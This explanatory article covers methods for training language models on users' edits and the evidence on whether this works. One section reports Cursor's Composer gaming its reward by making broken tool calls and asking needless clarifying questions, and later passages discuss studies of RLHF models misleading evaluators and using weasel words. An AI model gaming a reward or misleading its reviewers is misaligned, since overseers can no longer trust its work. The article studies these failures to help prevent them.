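DPO's main weakness is that the loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms. Values of −1 and −6 also give a margin of 0.5, but the corrected reply would be about a third as probable as before training. The lost probability goes to other responses, which may be worse. Berger and colleagues used a related preference method on its own and saw both texts become less probable in German.

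The best results came from imitating the post-edits first and then training on preferences. In German, before either step, the model gave the post-edit a higher probability than the draft in 58% of the test pairs that editors had changed. This rose to 62% after imitation and about 70% after both steps. Automatic quality scores also improved, though nobody counted the errors in the new translations.

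### Treating edits as a cost

The developer can also ignore what the user wrote and keep only the edit distance, *c*. A second model, the cost model *f*, learns to predict this distance from the context and the draft. Training picks the version of *f* with the smallest average squared error:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f(x_i,y_i)-c_i\right)^2$$

The language model then writes new responses, the cost model estimates how much editing each would need, and reinforcement learning makes the cheap ones more probable. The quantity to minimise, averaged over contexts and the model's own responses, is

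$$\hat f(x,y) + \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

The second term penalises the model for moving away from the reference. Without it, training could easily exploit mistakes in the cost model, which was fitted only to the logged drafts and may wrongly predict that an unusual response needs no editing. In their theory, Misra and colleagues add a further safeguard. They consider every cost model that fits the logs nearly as well as the best one, and use the highest cost that any of them predicts for each response. They call this impractical to compute in general and left reinforcement learning out of their experiments. The code editor Cursor does use reinforcement learning, but trains on whether programmers accept a suggestion.

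Even a perfect cost model would have the same faults as edit distance. Restyling the refund reply changes more text than correcting its date, so training would reward the drafting model more for learning the employee's taste than for learning the shop's policy.

### What the theory assumes about editors

Misra and colleagues' results for imitation and preference training depend on an assumption they call the balance equation:

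$$\frac{q(y' \mid x,y)}{q(y \mid x,y')} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ideal}}(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ideal}}(y \mid x)}$$

On the left, *q*(*y*′ | *x*, *y*) is the probability that a user who receives the draft *y* turns it into *y*′, and the lower term is the probability of the reverse edit. The right side compares how probable the two texts are under an ideal model.

Suppose the ideal model is nine times as likely to write 14 days as 30 days. For the equation to hold, users must be nine times as likely to change 30 to 14 as 14 to 30. The two rates could be 45% and 5%, or 18% and 2%. Users can therefore miss most errors, as long as their harmful edits become rarer in the same proportion.

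Real editors probably don't behave so neatly. A tired employee may miss more wrong dates without making fewer harmful edits. One who remembers an outdated policy may change "14" to "30" more often than "30" to "14", and the model would then learn the wrong date. Editors also sometimes add facts the model couldn't have known.

The theory also assumes that every draft has some chance of becoming the best response. For errors that nearly every editor misses, such as the wrong acronyms in Sarti and colleagues' study, γ may be close to zero, and imitation would then do little to remove them.

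Misra and colleagues also use the word "ideal" in a narrow sense. Their ideal model is the one that best balances needing few edits with staying close to the reference model. It is ideal for the people who edit, so an error they overlook doesn't count against it.

### Training several models and choosing among them

Each signal fails in different circumstances, so a developer may not know in advance which to use. And if the shop trains its model on one team's edits and then hires people who write differently, another model may suit the new hires better.

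Misra and colleagues therefore train several models on the same logs and let the new users' edits decide among them, a method they call LateEnsemble. The system tries each model once. For every later request, numbered *t*, it picks the model with the lowest value of

$$\text{average edit cost so far} - \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{\text{times used}}}$$

The subtracted term is larger for models that the system has used less, which gives them another chance after an unlucky start. The number α sets how much the system experiments. Suppose α is 10 and the shop has sent 100 replies:

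| Model | Times used | Average edits per reply | Value at the next request |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 10 | 7.2 |
| B | 30 | 12 | 8.1 |
| C | 10 | 13 | 6.2 |

The system would try model C next, although its drafts have needed the most editing so far. If C's drafts keep needing more editing, its value rises and the system returns to A. This process doesn't change any of the models, so it needs far fewer edits than retraining does.

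To test the methods, Misra and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, write summaries and emails. Another language model played the user and edited the drafts to fit a hidden list of preferences, such as "bullet points, parallel structure, brief". A thorough user applied the whole list, and a partial user applied a random selection of the preferences. They trained models with one type of user, on 20,000 summaries or 10,000 emails, then tested every model with the thorough user on 200 new documents. The table shows edit distance divided by the length of the draft, so lower is better.

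| Training method | Summaries, thorough user | Summaries, partial user | Emails, thorough user | Emails, partial user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Imitation and DPO in one loss | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| LateEnsemble | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Imitation improved summaries when the training user was thorough but hardly at all when the user was partial, as the theory predicts. DPO did better than imitation with partial users, but with thorough users its summaries were worse than those produced without training. Models trained with DPO, alone or in the combined loss, tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit, so the researchers cut off long repetitions before scoring.

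LateEnsemble did not come first in any column. It is supposed to avoid doing very badly, but its largest gap to the best method was 0.159, compared with 0.161 for the combined loss. That difference is far too small to matter given the variation across three runs. The results were similar when a different language model played the test user.

These experiments provide little evidence about correcting errors, because the hidden preferences concerned format, tone and style. *Actionable Feedback* also notes that the original 2024 version of this setup was not based on how real users edit. A simulated user that applies its list of preferences to every draft is much more consistent than an employee handling three chats at once.

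### Earlier systems that learned from corrections

Learning from post-edits goes back to RAND's glossary in the 1950s. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (2012) introduced a more general theory. In coactive learning, a system presents a result and the user returns a better one, which doesn't have to be the best possible. The goal is still for the system to produce results nearly as good as the best. *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving* (Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli, 2014) extended the theory to experts who make only small, local improvements, and measured the experts' effort. Misra and colleagues' partial edits and edit cost are closely related to these ideas.

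Translation researchers built systems that adapted while the translator worked. The system in "Learning from Post-Editing" (2014), by Denkowski, Dyer and Lavie, added each corrected sentence to its data before translating the next. Others worked on automatic post-editing, in which a second model learns to correct the first model's drafts. The translation conference WMT ran competitions in automatic post-editing and published records of the source, the draft and the post-edit, the same three parts as *x*, *y* and *y*′. Berger and colleagues trained on these records. Their earlier method, from 2023, compared the model's own translation with the post-edit and lowered the probability of words that appeared only in the translation.

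### Writing down what the user wants

A developer can also learn from edits without retraining the model. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) had a language model compare each draft with its edited version and write a short description of what the user seemed to want, such as "bullet points". For a new document, their method, CIPHER, finds the most similar earlier documents, combines their descriptions and adds the result to the model's instructions.

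This takes less compute than training a separate model for every user, and the user can read and correct the description. An employee who saw "prefers shorter delivery times" after the refund correction could replace it with "refunds take 14 days". The same misunderstanding would be much harder to find and fix inside a trained model.

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER over 200 rounds with GPT-4 as both the writer and the simulated user. Compared with no learning, the best versions reduced total edit distance by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. The user's preferences varied by document type, and methods that inferred a single description of them for all types increased the editing of summaries. CIPHER did not reliably distinguish the types either. For summaries, the best version's description was closer to the correct preference list than to the other four in just under half of the rounds.

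In a small check with three people, CIPHER's summaries needed a total edit distance of 211 on average, compared with 98 for summaries written with the true preferences. The researchers told these people which preferences to apply, so even they weren't editing for their own purposes.

### Marking a passage instead of rewriting it

An annotator who doesn't have time to rewrite a passage can mark it for the model to rewrite. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators highlighted what they liked and disliked in a model's answers and gave reasons. The model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time. Each version and the next formed a preference pair, so an answer with five disliked passages produced five pairs, each with one main change.

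Human judges preferred the resulting model to one trained on annotators' choices between two complete answers. On the Elo scale used in chess, it scored 1,634 to the other model's 1,465, which implies it would win about 73% of direct comparisons. Highlighting and explaining took annotators only 9% longer than choosing an answer. Training on every step was slightly better than training on only the original and final versions, but the difference was not statistically significant.

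CH-Wang and colleagues warn that DPO sometimes failed catastrophically on these step-by-step pairs, whose two texts are nearly identical. A different preference loss worked better. Most edit pairs from offices would also be nearly identical, since an employee who changes 30 to 14 leaves the rest of the reply alone.

### Edits of an older model's drafts

By the time a company has collected enough edits, it may have replaced the model that wrote the drafts. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem at Amazon, which had post-edits of translations from older systems and wanted to improve a newer, stronger model. The old post-edits were often worse overall than the new model's translations, but better in some respects, such as following the company's style guide.

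The editors stayed close to the drafts they were given. Of about 24,000 Hindi post-edits, 55% were closer to the old system's draft and 24% were closer to the new model's translation. Training the new model to imitate these edits would therefore also teach it some of the old system's wording.

The researchers' own loss reduces the probability of both the old draft and its post-edit, but reduces the draft's more. It also penalises the model if its own original translation becomes less probable, and limits how far its predictions can shift at each word. The model learns which faults the editors removed without having to copy their sentences.

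| Training method for Hindi | Change in segments passing all seven quality checks |
|---|---|
| Imitation | +1.8 percentage points |
| DPO | −0.4 |
| StalePO | +14.9 |

A language model checked the translations, and professional translators who assessed a subset found a similar gain of 13.8 points. In Turkish, the gain was 4.6 points. Most of the Hindi improvement was in style and fluency, which is unsurprising because the researchers had selected edits of that kind. But the share of Hindi segments that passed the accuracy check fell by 5.4 points.

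Ranking the models by edit distance would have put the wrong one first. Imitation brought the model's translations closest to the saved post-edits, while StalePO moved them further away than they had been before training. A company that compares a new model's drafts with old post-edits could therefore reject the better model. Dhaipule and colleagues add that their method can't improve a model that is already better than the post-edits in every respect, and that imitation is more suitable when the post-edits are better throughout.

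### Continuing from the edited text

An edit can also improve the draft while the user is still working on it. Suppose the refund reply says "within 30 days, so please wait until the end of next month before contacting us". The employee changes 30 to 14 and deletes the rest of the sentence, and the model writes a new ending that fits the correction. *In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee et al., 2025) compared this with the usual approach of describing the error in a new chat message. In a chat, the old draft remains in the conversation, and the model may repeat the error or change something that was already right.

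They tested both approaches on mathematics, science, coding and logic problems, using software in place of human editors. On a set of difficult science questions, the small model Gemma 3 4B initially answered 6% correctly. After nine rounds it had solved 53% with in-place edits and 27% with chat messages. Pasting the edited text into a new chat message gave 52%, so for this model most of the benefit came from correcting the text itself. The software that wrote the feedback had the right answers, which an office editor often doesn't.

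Fifteen researchers also refined summaries of papers they knew, using both in-place editing and chat messages. They found in-place editing less tiring and were more satisfied with the results, but gave the highest ratings to a mixture of the two. Chat messages were more useful when the researchers wanted to restructure a text or didn't know how to fix a passage themselves. Most commercial providers don't let users make a model continue from an edited response, so Choi and colleagues tested only open models.

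Such an edit doesn't permanently change the model, so its next refund reply may include the 30-day figure again. A developer who wants to train on the correction has to save the text at the moment of the edit. Otherwise, comparing the first draft with the final reply would credit the employee with the ending that the model wrote.

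## Does training on edits improve models, and what goes wrong?

Training on edits usually moves a model's drafts closer to what the editors would have sent, but it doesn't always make the drafts more accurate. In one careful experiment, it made them clearly less accurate. The most informative recent evidence comes from Abridge, which makes the medical scribe the Irvine clinicians used, and from Cursor, which retrains its coding model on users' behaviour several times a day.

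### Edits that add what the model couldn't know

*Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) analysed the clinician's assessment and plan in notes from 30,000 patient visits between 2023 and 2026. Abridge's AI scribe had drafted each note and a clinician had edited it. The paper estimates that over 45% of the notes contained at least one ungrounded edit, a change to the medical content that the model's input did not support.

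The estimate is rough. A language model that labelled the edits flagged 57% of the notes. One of the researchers reviewed a random 20 and agreed with the label in 80% of them, which gives the estimate of 45.6% (80% of 57%). With only 20 notes reviewed, the figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 33% to 52%. It also leaves out ungrounded edits in notes that the model failed to flag.

An ungrounded edit can still be correct. The clinician may have seen a lab result that arrived later, or measured something without saying the number aloud, as the hand surgeons at Irvine probably did. But a model trained to imitate the edited note can only match it by producing a plausible lab result without evidence, because the real one isn't in the input. At the shop, employees who know about a delay at one bank might add "your bank is taking longer than usual" to their replies. A model trained to imitate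 those replies could add the same sentence when the customer's bank has no delay.

Jeong and colleagues divide each edited note into atomic edits, the smallest changes that each have a single reason behind them. They then classify each edit in three ways to find the ones worth learning from.

| Distinction | Example of one kind | Example of the other |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical or non-clinical | Clinical: "antibiotics" becomes "vancomycin" | Non-clinical: a paragraph becomes a bulleted list |
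| Grounded or ungrounded | Grounded: the clinician adds a consultation that an earlier note records | Ungrounded: the clinician adds a lab result that appears in none of the notes |
| Global (general) or personal | Global: the clinician corrects which intensive care unit treated the patient | Personal: "year old" becomes "y.o." |

Only clinical edits can be grounded or ungrounded. A global edit is one most clinicians would make, while a personal edit reflects one clinician's habits. Most personal edits are non-clinical, but some are clinical because clinicians also differ in how much detail and hedging they want.

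### Raw and filtered edits

Real clinicians' edits aren't public, so Jeong and colleagues built a semi-synthetic set of edits from MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records. Three small open models read the notes from a patient's stay and drafted the section of the discharge summary that describes the stay. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft, changing first its content and then its style to match the summary a clinician had written for that patient. Nurse practitioners examined 25 of these edits and found all of them reasonable.

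The researchers trained each model to imitate the edited summaries, with or without filtering. The filter undoes individual edits rather than discarding whole summaries, removing ungrounded additions and restoring the draft's wording. The table shows results for two of the models, with accuracy scored from 1 to 5.

| Model | Training | Overlap with clinicians' medical terms (0 to 1) | Claims the notes support | Accuracy score |
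|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | None | 0.23 | 86% | 2.3 |
| | Raw edits | 0.36 | 80% | 2.1 |
| | Grounded edits only | 0.36 | 88% | 3.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 0.25 | 90% | 3.4 |
| | Raw edits | 0.38 | 75% | 1.9 |
| | Grounded edits only | 0.37 | 88% | 3.3 |

Training on raw edits brought the summaries closer to the clinicians' own but made them less faithful to the record. The share of unsupported claims in Qwen's summaries rose from one in ten to one in four. The third model, Llama 3.1 8B, showed the same pattern, with its accuracy score falling from 2.9 to 2.0. For Gemma and Qwen, filtering kept more than nine tenths of the gain in overlap with the clinicians' summaries and removed most or all of the damage. A developer who measured only that overlap would have preferred the raw edits, at least for Qwen.

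Nurse practitioners also compared summaries for ten patients, judging only how well the notes supported each summary. They judged the untrained model's summaries better supported than those of the model trained on raw edits in eight of the ten cases. The model trained on grounded edits did better than the untrained model in three cases, equally well in six and worse in one. When the filter also removed personal edits, the trained model did better in five cases and worse in four. Ten patients are too few for exact percentages, though the result for raw edits agrees with the automatic measures.

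Training on the clinicians' original summaries also made the models less faithful. The problem can therefore arise whenever people write with knowledge the model lacks, not only when they edit.

### How good does the filter have to be?

The filter depends on a tagger, a language model (again GPT-5.5) that labels every edit. The tagger agreed with experts on whether an edit was grounded in 75% to 80% of cases, and on whether it was clinical in 75%. It agreed on whether an edit was global or personal in 13 of 25 cases, which is about chance. The experts were unanimous on only 16 of those 25, so "personal" may not be a clear enough category to train on.

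An imperfect filter still helps. The researchers varied the share of flagged edits that they undid for Qwen, and the accuracy score rose steadily.

| Ungrounded edits undone | Accuracy score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.9 |
| 30% | 2.2 |
| 50% | 2.4 |
| 75% | 2.7 |
| 100% | 3.3 |

Undoing 75% of the flagged edits recovered only slightly more than half of what undoing all of them did, so nearly half of the recovery came from the last quarter. The choice of tagger also mattered. With Claude Opus 4.8 in place of GPT-5.5, Qwen's score came back to 2.9.

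These results may not apply to ordinary offices. The simulated edits were very heavy, lengthening Qwen's drafts from an average of 107 words to 305, while the Davis physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in their notes. Lighter editing would probably add less unsupported material and do less damage. MIMIC-III may also lack some notes that the clinicians had, which would make grounded edits look ungrounded. The researchers used Abridge's 30,000 real notes to design the categories, not to train a model, so nobody has yet shown the same harm from training on real clinicians' edits.

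The filter would also mishandle the refund reply if the shop had never given the model its policy. It would treat the correction to 14 days as ungrounded and restore the incorrect 30 days in the text that the model learns to imitate. Leaving that sentence out of the training data would be safer. Adding the policy to the model's input would be better still, because the edit would then be grounded and the model could learn to look up the number.

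### What Cursor learns from programmers

Cursor has published results from training on real users, although the figures are the company's own. Its earlier system, Tab, predicts what a programmer will type next and shows a suggestion that the programmer can accept with one key. A simplified version of its reward appears in an undated post by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. The model earns 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one that the programmer rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion earns on average

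$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when it has at least a 25% chance of acceptance. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them 28% more often. Multiplying the two (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) shows that the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. Programmers got about as much help as before with fewer interruptions, which is an improvement, but it doesn't tell us whether the accepted code had fewer errors.

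Cursor now trains Composer, the model behind its coding agent, in a similar way. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words and pieces of words) from users' sessions with the current version and converts the users' reactions into rewards. It then updates the model, tests it for regressions and releases it. Because the cycle is so short, each version learns from reactions to its own work, and Cursor largely avoids the problem Amazon had with post-edits of an older system's translations.

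In a comparison on live users, edits by the trained version of Composer 1.5 stayed in the code 2.28% more often. Users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues don't give sample sizes or margins of error, or say whether the percentages are relative changes or percentage points. Persistence and satisfaction are close to what the training rewards, so a rise in them shows that the training worked as intended but is weaker evidence that the code was more often correct.

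### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

Reward gaming (or reward hacking) happens when training raises a model's score without producing the behaviour the score was supposed to measure. Jackson and colleagues report two cases.

Composer calls tools to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so a broken call never earned a negative reward. Suppose success earns +1, failure earns −1, and the model succeeds at a hard task 30% of the time. A real attempt then earns −0.4 on average and a broken call earns 0, so training favours the broken call. Composer began to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

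In the other case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user needless clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, and code it didn't write couldn't count against it. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, asking never became the worse choice, however rarely the model edited. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

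A system that drafts customer replies could go wrong in much the same way. If a shop trains the model on edit distance but leaves out drafts that employees throw away, the model isn't penalized for useless drafts. If the shop includes those drafts but still rewards a low edit distance, "Your refund is on its way" may score better than a reply with a date, because there is no date to correct. The shop would have to count discarded drafts as failures and check separately whether the replies answer the question.

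Jackson and colleagues argue that reward gaming is more likely to be caught with real users than in a simulation, because people who need working code complain when they don't get it. They treat each attempt as a bug report about the reward. The two published cases partly support this, but both left visible traces, in failed tool calls and missing edits, and users don't complain about errors they don't notice.

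### Missed errors count as approval

*Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, describes two ways Cursor measures the quality of its agent's work. The first is the Keep Rate, the fraction of the agent's proposed changes that remain in the user's code after fixed intervals. The second uses a language model to read the user's next messages. Pasting in an error report counts against the agent, while Heule and Katz take moving on to the next feature as a strong sign that the agent did its job.

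The programmer who accepted the faulty refund function without reading it would look satisfied by both measures. Cursor uses these measures to compare versions of the software around the model, but a training reward based on the same behaviour would miss the same errors. Later checks would catch errors that someone eventually fixes, but the feedback would arrive more slowly.

Missed errors are also likely to outnumber corrections when editors are weak. In the earlier example of 1,000 drafts, the shop's employees fixed 33 wrong replies and sent another 67 uncorrected. A developer who trains the model to imitate all the sent replies would include about twice as many missed errors as corrections. Jeong and colleagues' filter wouldn't catch the missed errors, because it examines only what the editor changed.

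We know less about how badly the errors that editors miss harm a model trained on their edits. The nearest test is in *ContextRL* (2026), which trained a model that works with both images and text on 50,000 responses. The share of flawed responses that had passed as correct varied from 0% to 30%. As that share grew, performance fell on most benchmarks, most clearly in reasoning. These responses weren't human edits, however, and the errors an office misses may be more scattered and so do less harm, or more alike and so do more.

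In the same work, the model that judged the responses recognised more of the flawed ones when the researchers gave it more reference material. The shop could likewise have a second model compare each sent reply with the refund policy and the order record before the reply enters the training data. The shop could also remove or correct any saved reply that a customer complains about.

### Does rewarding approval teach a model to look correct?

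Edit distance falls when a model makes fewer errors, but also when its errors become harder to see. Suppose 1,000 drafts contain 50 obvious errors, of which editors catch 90%, and 50 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. Training could remove the obvious errors and leave the subtle ones. In a worse case, it could remove only half of the obvious errors and turn the other half into subtle ones.

| Per 1,000 drafts | Before training | Obvious errors removed | Half of them made subtle |
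|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Subtle errors | 50 | 50 | 75 |
| Errors corrected | 50 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Errors sent | 50 | 45 | 67.5 |

If the obvious errors disappear, corrections fall by 90%, but the errors that reach customers fall by only 10%. If half of the obvious errors become subtle instead of disappearing, corrections still fall by 85%, but customers receive more errors than before.

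A reward that depends on what editors notice is enough to produce the imbalance, even without deception by the model. It is harder to establish whether training actually makes errors more subtle, but *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that it does. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce responses that people rate highly. After this training, the models were no better at answering questions or writing programs, but evaluators working under time pressure accepted wrong answers more often, by 24.1% for questions and 18.3% for programs. The paper also found that the trained model wrote partly incorrect programs that passed every test the evaluators had designed. Its programs were less readable and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for.

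Those results are now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and very easy to game. They corrected the bugs in one experiment and found no evidence for the original claim. By their account, the reward in the programming experiment came from passing the two easiest tests for each problem rather than from human ratings, so it would have been a poor model of human approval even without the bugs. They don't dispute that training on human feedback creates incentives to mislead people, which they consider clear in theory and already visible in deployed systems.

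*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides separate evidence that approval can rise while honesty falls. Training on feedback raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. It also increased all four kinds of misleading language the researchers measured. On questions about politics, weasel words rose by 9.8%, empty rhetoric by 6.1%, unverified claims by 4.2%, and paltering (using true statements to give a false impression) by 4.1%.

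None of these experiments rewarded a model for needing fewer edits, and an editor who must send the reply under their own name may check it more closely than someone who only rates it. It is reasonable to worry that training a model on edit distance would make its remaining errors harder to catch, but no study seems to have tested this.

One precaution is to test the model against known answers, so that a solution that only looks correct gets no credit. Cursor does this with CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' sessions, which measures both the correctness of solutions and the agent's behavior. If persistence rises while correctness on such a test stays flat, users are probably approving more code without getting better code.

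Another approach is to tell the model during training how strict each evaluator is. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), researchers attached such labels to the training examples and then tested the model under labels for strict evaluation. Its rate of wrong agreement fell from 47.9% to 21.6%, and its accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. Shuffled labels brought no benefit, so the improvement depended on correct labels. The results varied widely across nine runs. To apply the method to edits, developers would label a reply that someone had checked against the policy differently from one that an employee sent after two seconds, then ask the model for drafts that would pass the careful check.

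### What happens as edits become rarer?

As a model improves, its editors have less to correct, so its developer has less to learn from. The quality of the edits can also fall. Suppose the shop's employees catch a third of the errors and introduce errors into 0.5% of correct drafts.

| Per 10,000 drafts | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with an error | 1,000 | 100 |
| Errors corrected | 333 | 33 |
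| Correct drafts made wrong | 45 | 50 |
| Harmful share of these edits | 12% | 60% |

With the new model, most edits to facts introduce errors, so preference training would teach it more errors than corrections. This happens when the error rate in the drafts is below about 1.5% in this example, which is also the point at which editing stops improving them. The rates are invented, and nobody seems to have tested the prediction on real edits. Stylistic changes would also make up a growing share of the logged edits, unless employees stopped making them.

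Editors would make only about 83 changes of fact in 10,000 of the new model's drafts, so a second person could check them all against the policy in a few hours. The developer could then train only on the confirmed changes, which would exclude the harmful edits but would not catch the 67 errors that nobody noticed.

Scale is another difficulty for a small organisation. Jackson and colleagues describe their reward as noisy and need large batches to see any progress, even with billions of tokens in each cycle. A shop with a few thousand replies a month has far less data. It would probably do better to write "refunds take 14 days" into the model's instructions, which requires one confirmed edit and no training.

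For coding agents, Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but "crisper", because a user who returns after several hours judges finished work rather than a single edit. That may well be true of the overall verdict, but it is less helpful for finding the mistake, since a single final reward can obscure one bad step among hundreds. Cursor has responded by training a later version with written feedback on particular mistakes, according to *Cursor's Composer 2.5 Brings Smarter, More Reliable AI Coding Agents*. A user's message that "refunds take 14 days, not 30" contains much the same kind of information, and a developer who records it only as a dissatisfied follow-up loses most of that information.

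## What helps editors catch more errors?

Catching more errors would protect readers and improve the model's training data, because a model can't learn from corrections that editors didn't make. But few studies have tested ways to help editors catch more. According to *From authoring to editing*, an article on trainee doctors' use of AI notes, studies of AI scribes in everyday use measure documentation time and workload, not whether clinicians catch errors. Much of the evidence therefore comes from translation experiments and research on airport X-ray screening.

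### Highlighting likely errors

Highlights show an editor where to look. In Sarti and colleagues' experiment, 18 translators had highlights, and each saw one of three kinds. For the first kind, three other translators had corrected the same drafts beforehand, and the software highlighted whatever at least two of them had changed. An office couldn't do this without editing every draft first, so this kind mainly shows how good highlights could become. The second kind came from XCOMET, a model trained on translation errors that people had marked. The third kind was based on the translation model's uncertainty. The software ran the model ten times with random parts switched off and highlighted words whose probability varied a lot.

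| Highlights | Planted errors highlighted | Planted errors caught | Major errors left, Italian | Major errors left, Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44% | 19 | 24 |
| People's corrections | 65% | 63% | 6 | 32 |
| Model's uncertainty | 100% | 60% | 42 | 18 |
| Trained detector | 62% | 60% | 28 | 30 |

All three kinds of highlight helped translators catch the planted errors. The last two columns count major errors in an annotated sample, and those results are much less encouraging. Italian translators with automatic highlights left more major errors than those without. There were only three translators for each language and kind of highlight, so individual differences could explain much of this. Even so, the experiment doesn't show that automatic highlights make the whole text more accurate.

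Editors sometimes miss errors even when they are highlighted. The uncertainty method marked the sentence with the missing "not" in both languages, yet only two of the six translators who saw the highlight corrected it, compared with three of six who had no highlights. False alarms are a likely reason. Translators changed only 20% to 28% of the text that the automatic methods highlighted, so they had good reason to doubt any given highlight.

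Most translators said the highlights did not influence their editing or help them find errors they would otherwise have missed. One translator called them "more of an eye distraction". Results on the planted errors suggest that some translators benefited without noticing. The highlights had no consistent effect on speed.

Highlights could also draw attention away from the rest of the text. In social media posts, Dutch translators with highlights changed 7% to 11% of the unmarked text, while those without highlights changed 15% to 17% of the same passages. In Italian, translators with highlights changed more of the unmarked text than those without (13% to 18%, compared with 4% to 7%). These figures measure how much text translators changed, not how many errors they missed. The results for one planted error, an invented addition, are consistent with highlights drawing attention away from unmarked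 text. All six translators without highlights removed it, compared with only three of the six whose detector had failed to mark it.

More accurate highlights may work better. In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (Kamei, Sakata and colleagues, 2026), 12 people answered questions about fictional company documents using AI answers, some of which contained planted errors. A detector had marked nearly all the faulty sentences. Participants answered 78% of the questions correctly without highlights, 84% with highlights in one colour, and 88% when separate colours marked contradictions of the source and unsupported claims. Adding a written explanation did not measurably improve accuracy further (87%), although participants ranked that version as the most useful. They also opened the source documents less often when they had explanations.

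Accuracy was 79% on answers whose highlights the researchers had reversed, compared with 90% on answers with normal highlights. The answers with reversed highlights came last and covered different documents, so the highlights may not explain the whole difference. The participants also didn't edit anything.

### Links to the source

If the draft refund reply linked "30 days" to the shop's policy, the employee could check the number with one click. *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) tested such links with 46 clinicians and medical students, who read AI summaries of invented patients' records. Clicking a sentence opened the original note and highlighted the passage that best matched it.

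Participants gave the interface an average usability score of 86 out of 100, and several said it saved them from searching through long notes. But Parambath and colleagues didn't measure error detection or checking time, and they say their study can't show whether the links help clinicians find unsupported claims.

The links can also mislead, because the software matched sentences in the summary to the passages that seemed most similar in meaning, and a sentence about continuing a drug can be very similar to one about stopping it. Clicking the link would reveal the contradiction, but a clinician who takes the link itself as proof would miss it. Because the links start from sentences in the summary, they also can't reveal anything the summary left out.

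Visible sources can help people find errors, but they can also make an answer look better supported than it is. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), people detected more false statements when web search results appeared beside the AI's text, although they then rated the AI less favourably. A company that judges its drafting tool by user satisfaction might therefore remove a feature that helps people find errors. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked AI answers, some with highlights connecting the reasoning to facts in the question. The highlights helped them recognise correct answers (84%, up from 79%) but made them worse at recognising wrong ones, of which they identified only 55%.

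### Planted errors

An organisation can also put known errors into some drafts and count how many its editors correct. This gives a catch rate, which an ordinary log of edits lacks. Suppose the editors catch 40 of 100 planted errors. If they also fixed 33 real errors in the same period, the drafts probably contained about 83 real errors (33 divided by 0.4). Allowing only for chance in the planted sample, the range is roughly 66 to 107. The accuracy of the estimate also depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones.

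No study seems to have tried planting errors in AI drafts during everyday work, but airports have done something similar for years. Their software inserts stored X-ray images of weapons into images of passengers' bags. When a screener reports a threat, the software immediately shows whether it was planted. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the inserted image.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) analysed about 1.2 million planted threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The images appeared in 2.9% of bags. Screeners who caught more of them were also more likely to catch real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle through.

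It took about 100 planted images per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. Buser and colleagues found that reliability rose with the number of images as a standard formula predicts:

$$r_{\text{new}} = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

Here *r* is the present reliability and *k* is the factor by which the number of images increases. A reliability of 0.9, which they consider ideal when scores have consequences for individuals, would take nearly 400 images. An employee who edits 40 drafts a day, 3% of them with a planted error, would see about six planted errors a week and need well over a year to see that many. The shop could estimate its whole team's catch rate much sooner.

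Planting errors might also help people notice rare ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for letters that appeared in few of the displays. In one experiment, adding displays with planted targets raised detection of the real targets from 68% to 76%. Eye tracking showed that the students looked first at shapes resembling the usual planted target, and didn't inspect more of each display. When every planted target was of one kind, detection of the other kind didn't improve. If this holds for text, planting wrong dates would help editors notice wrong dates but not a missing "not".

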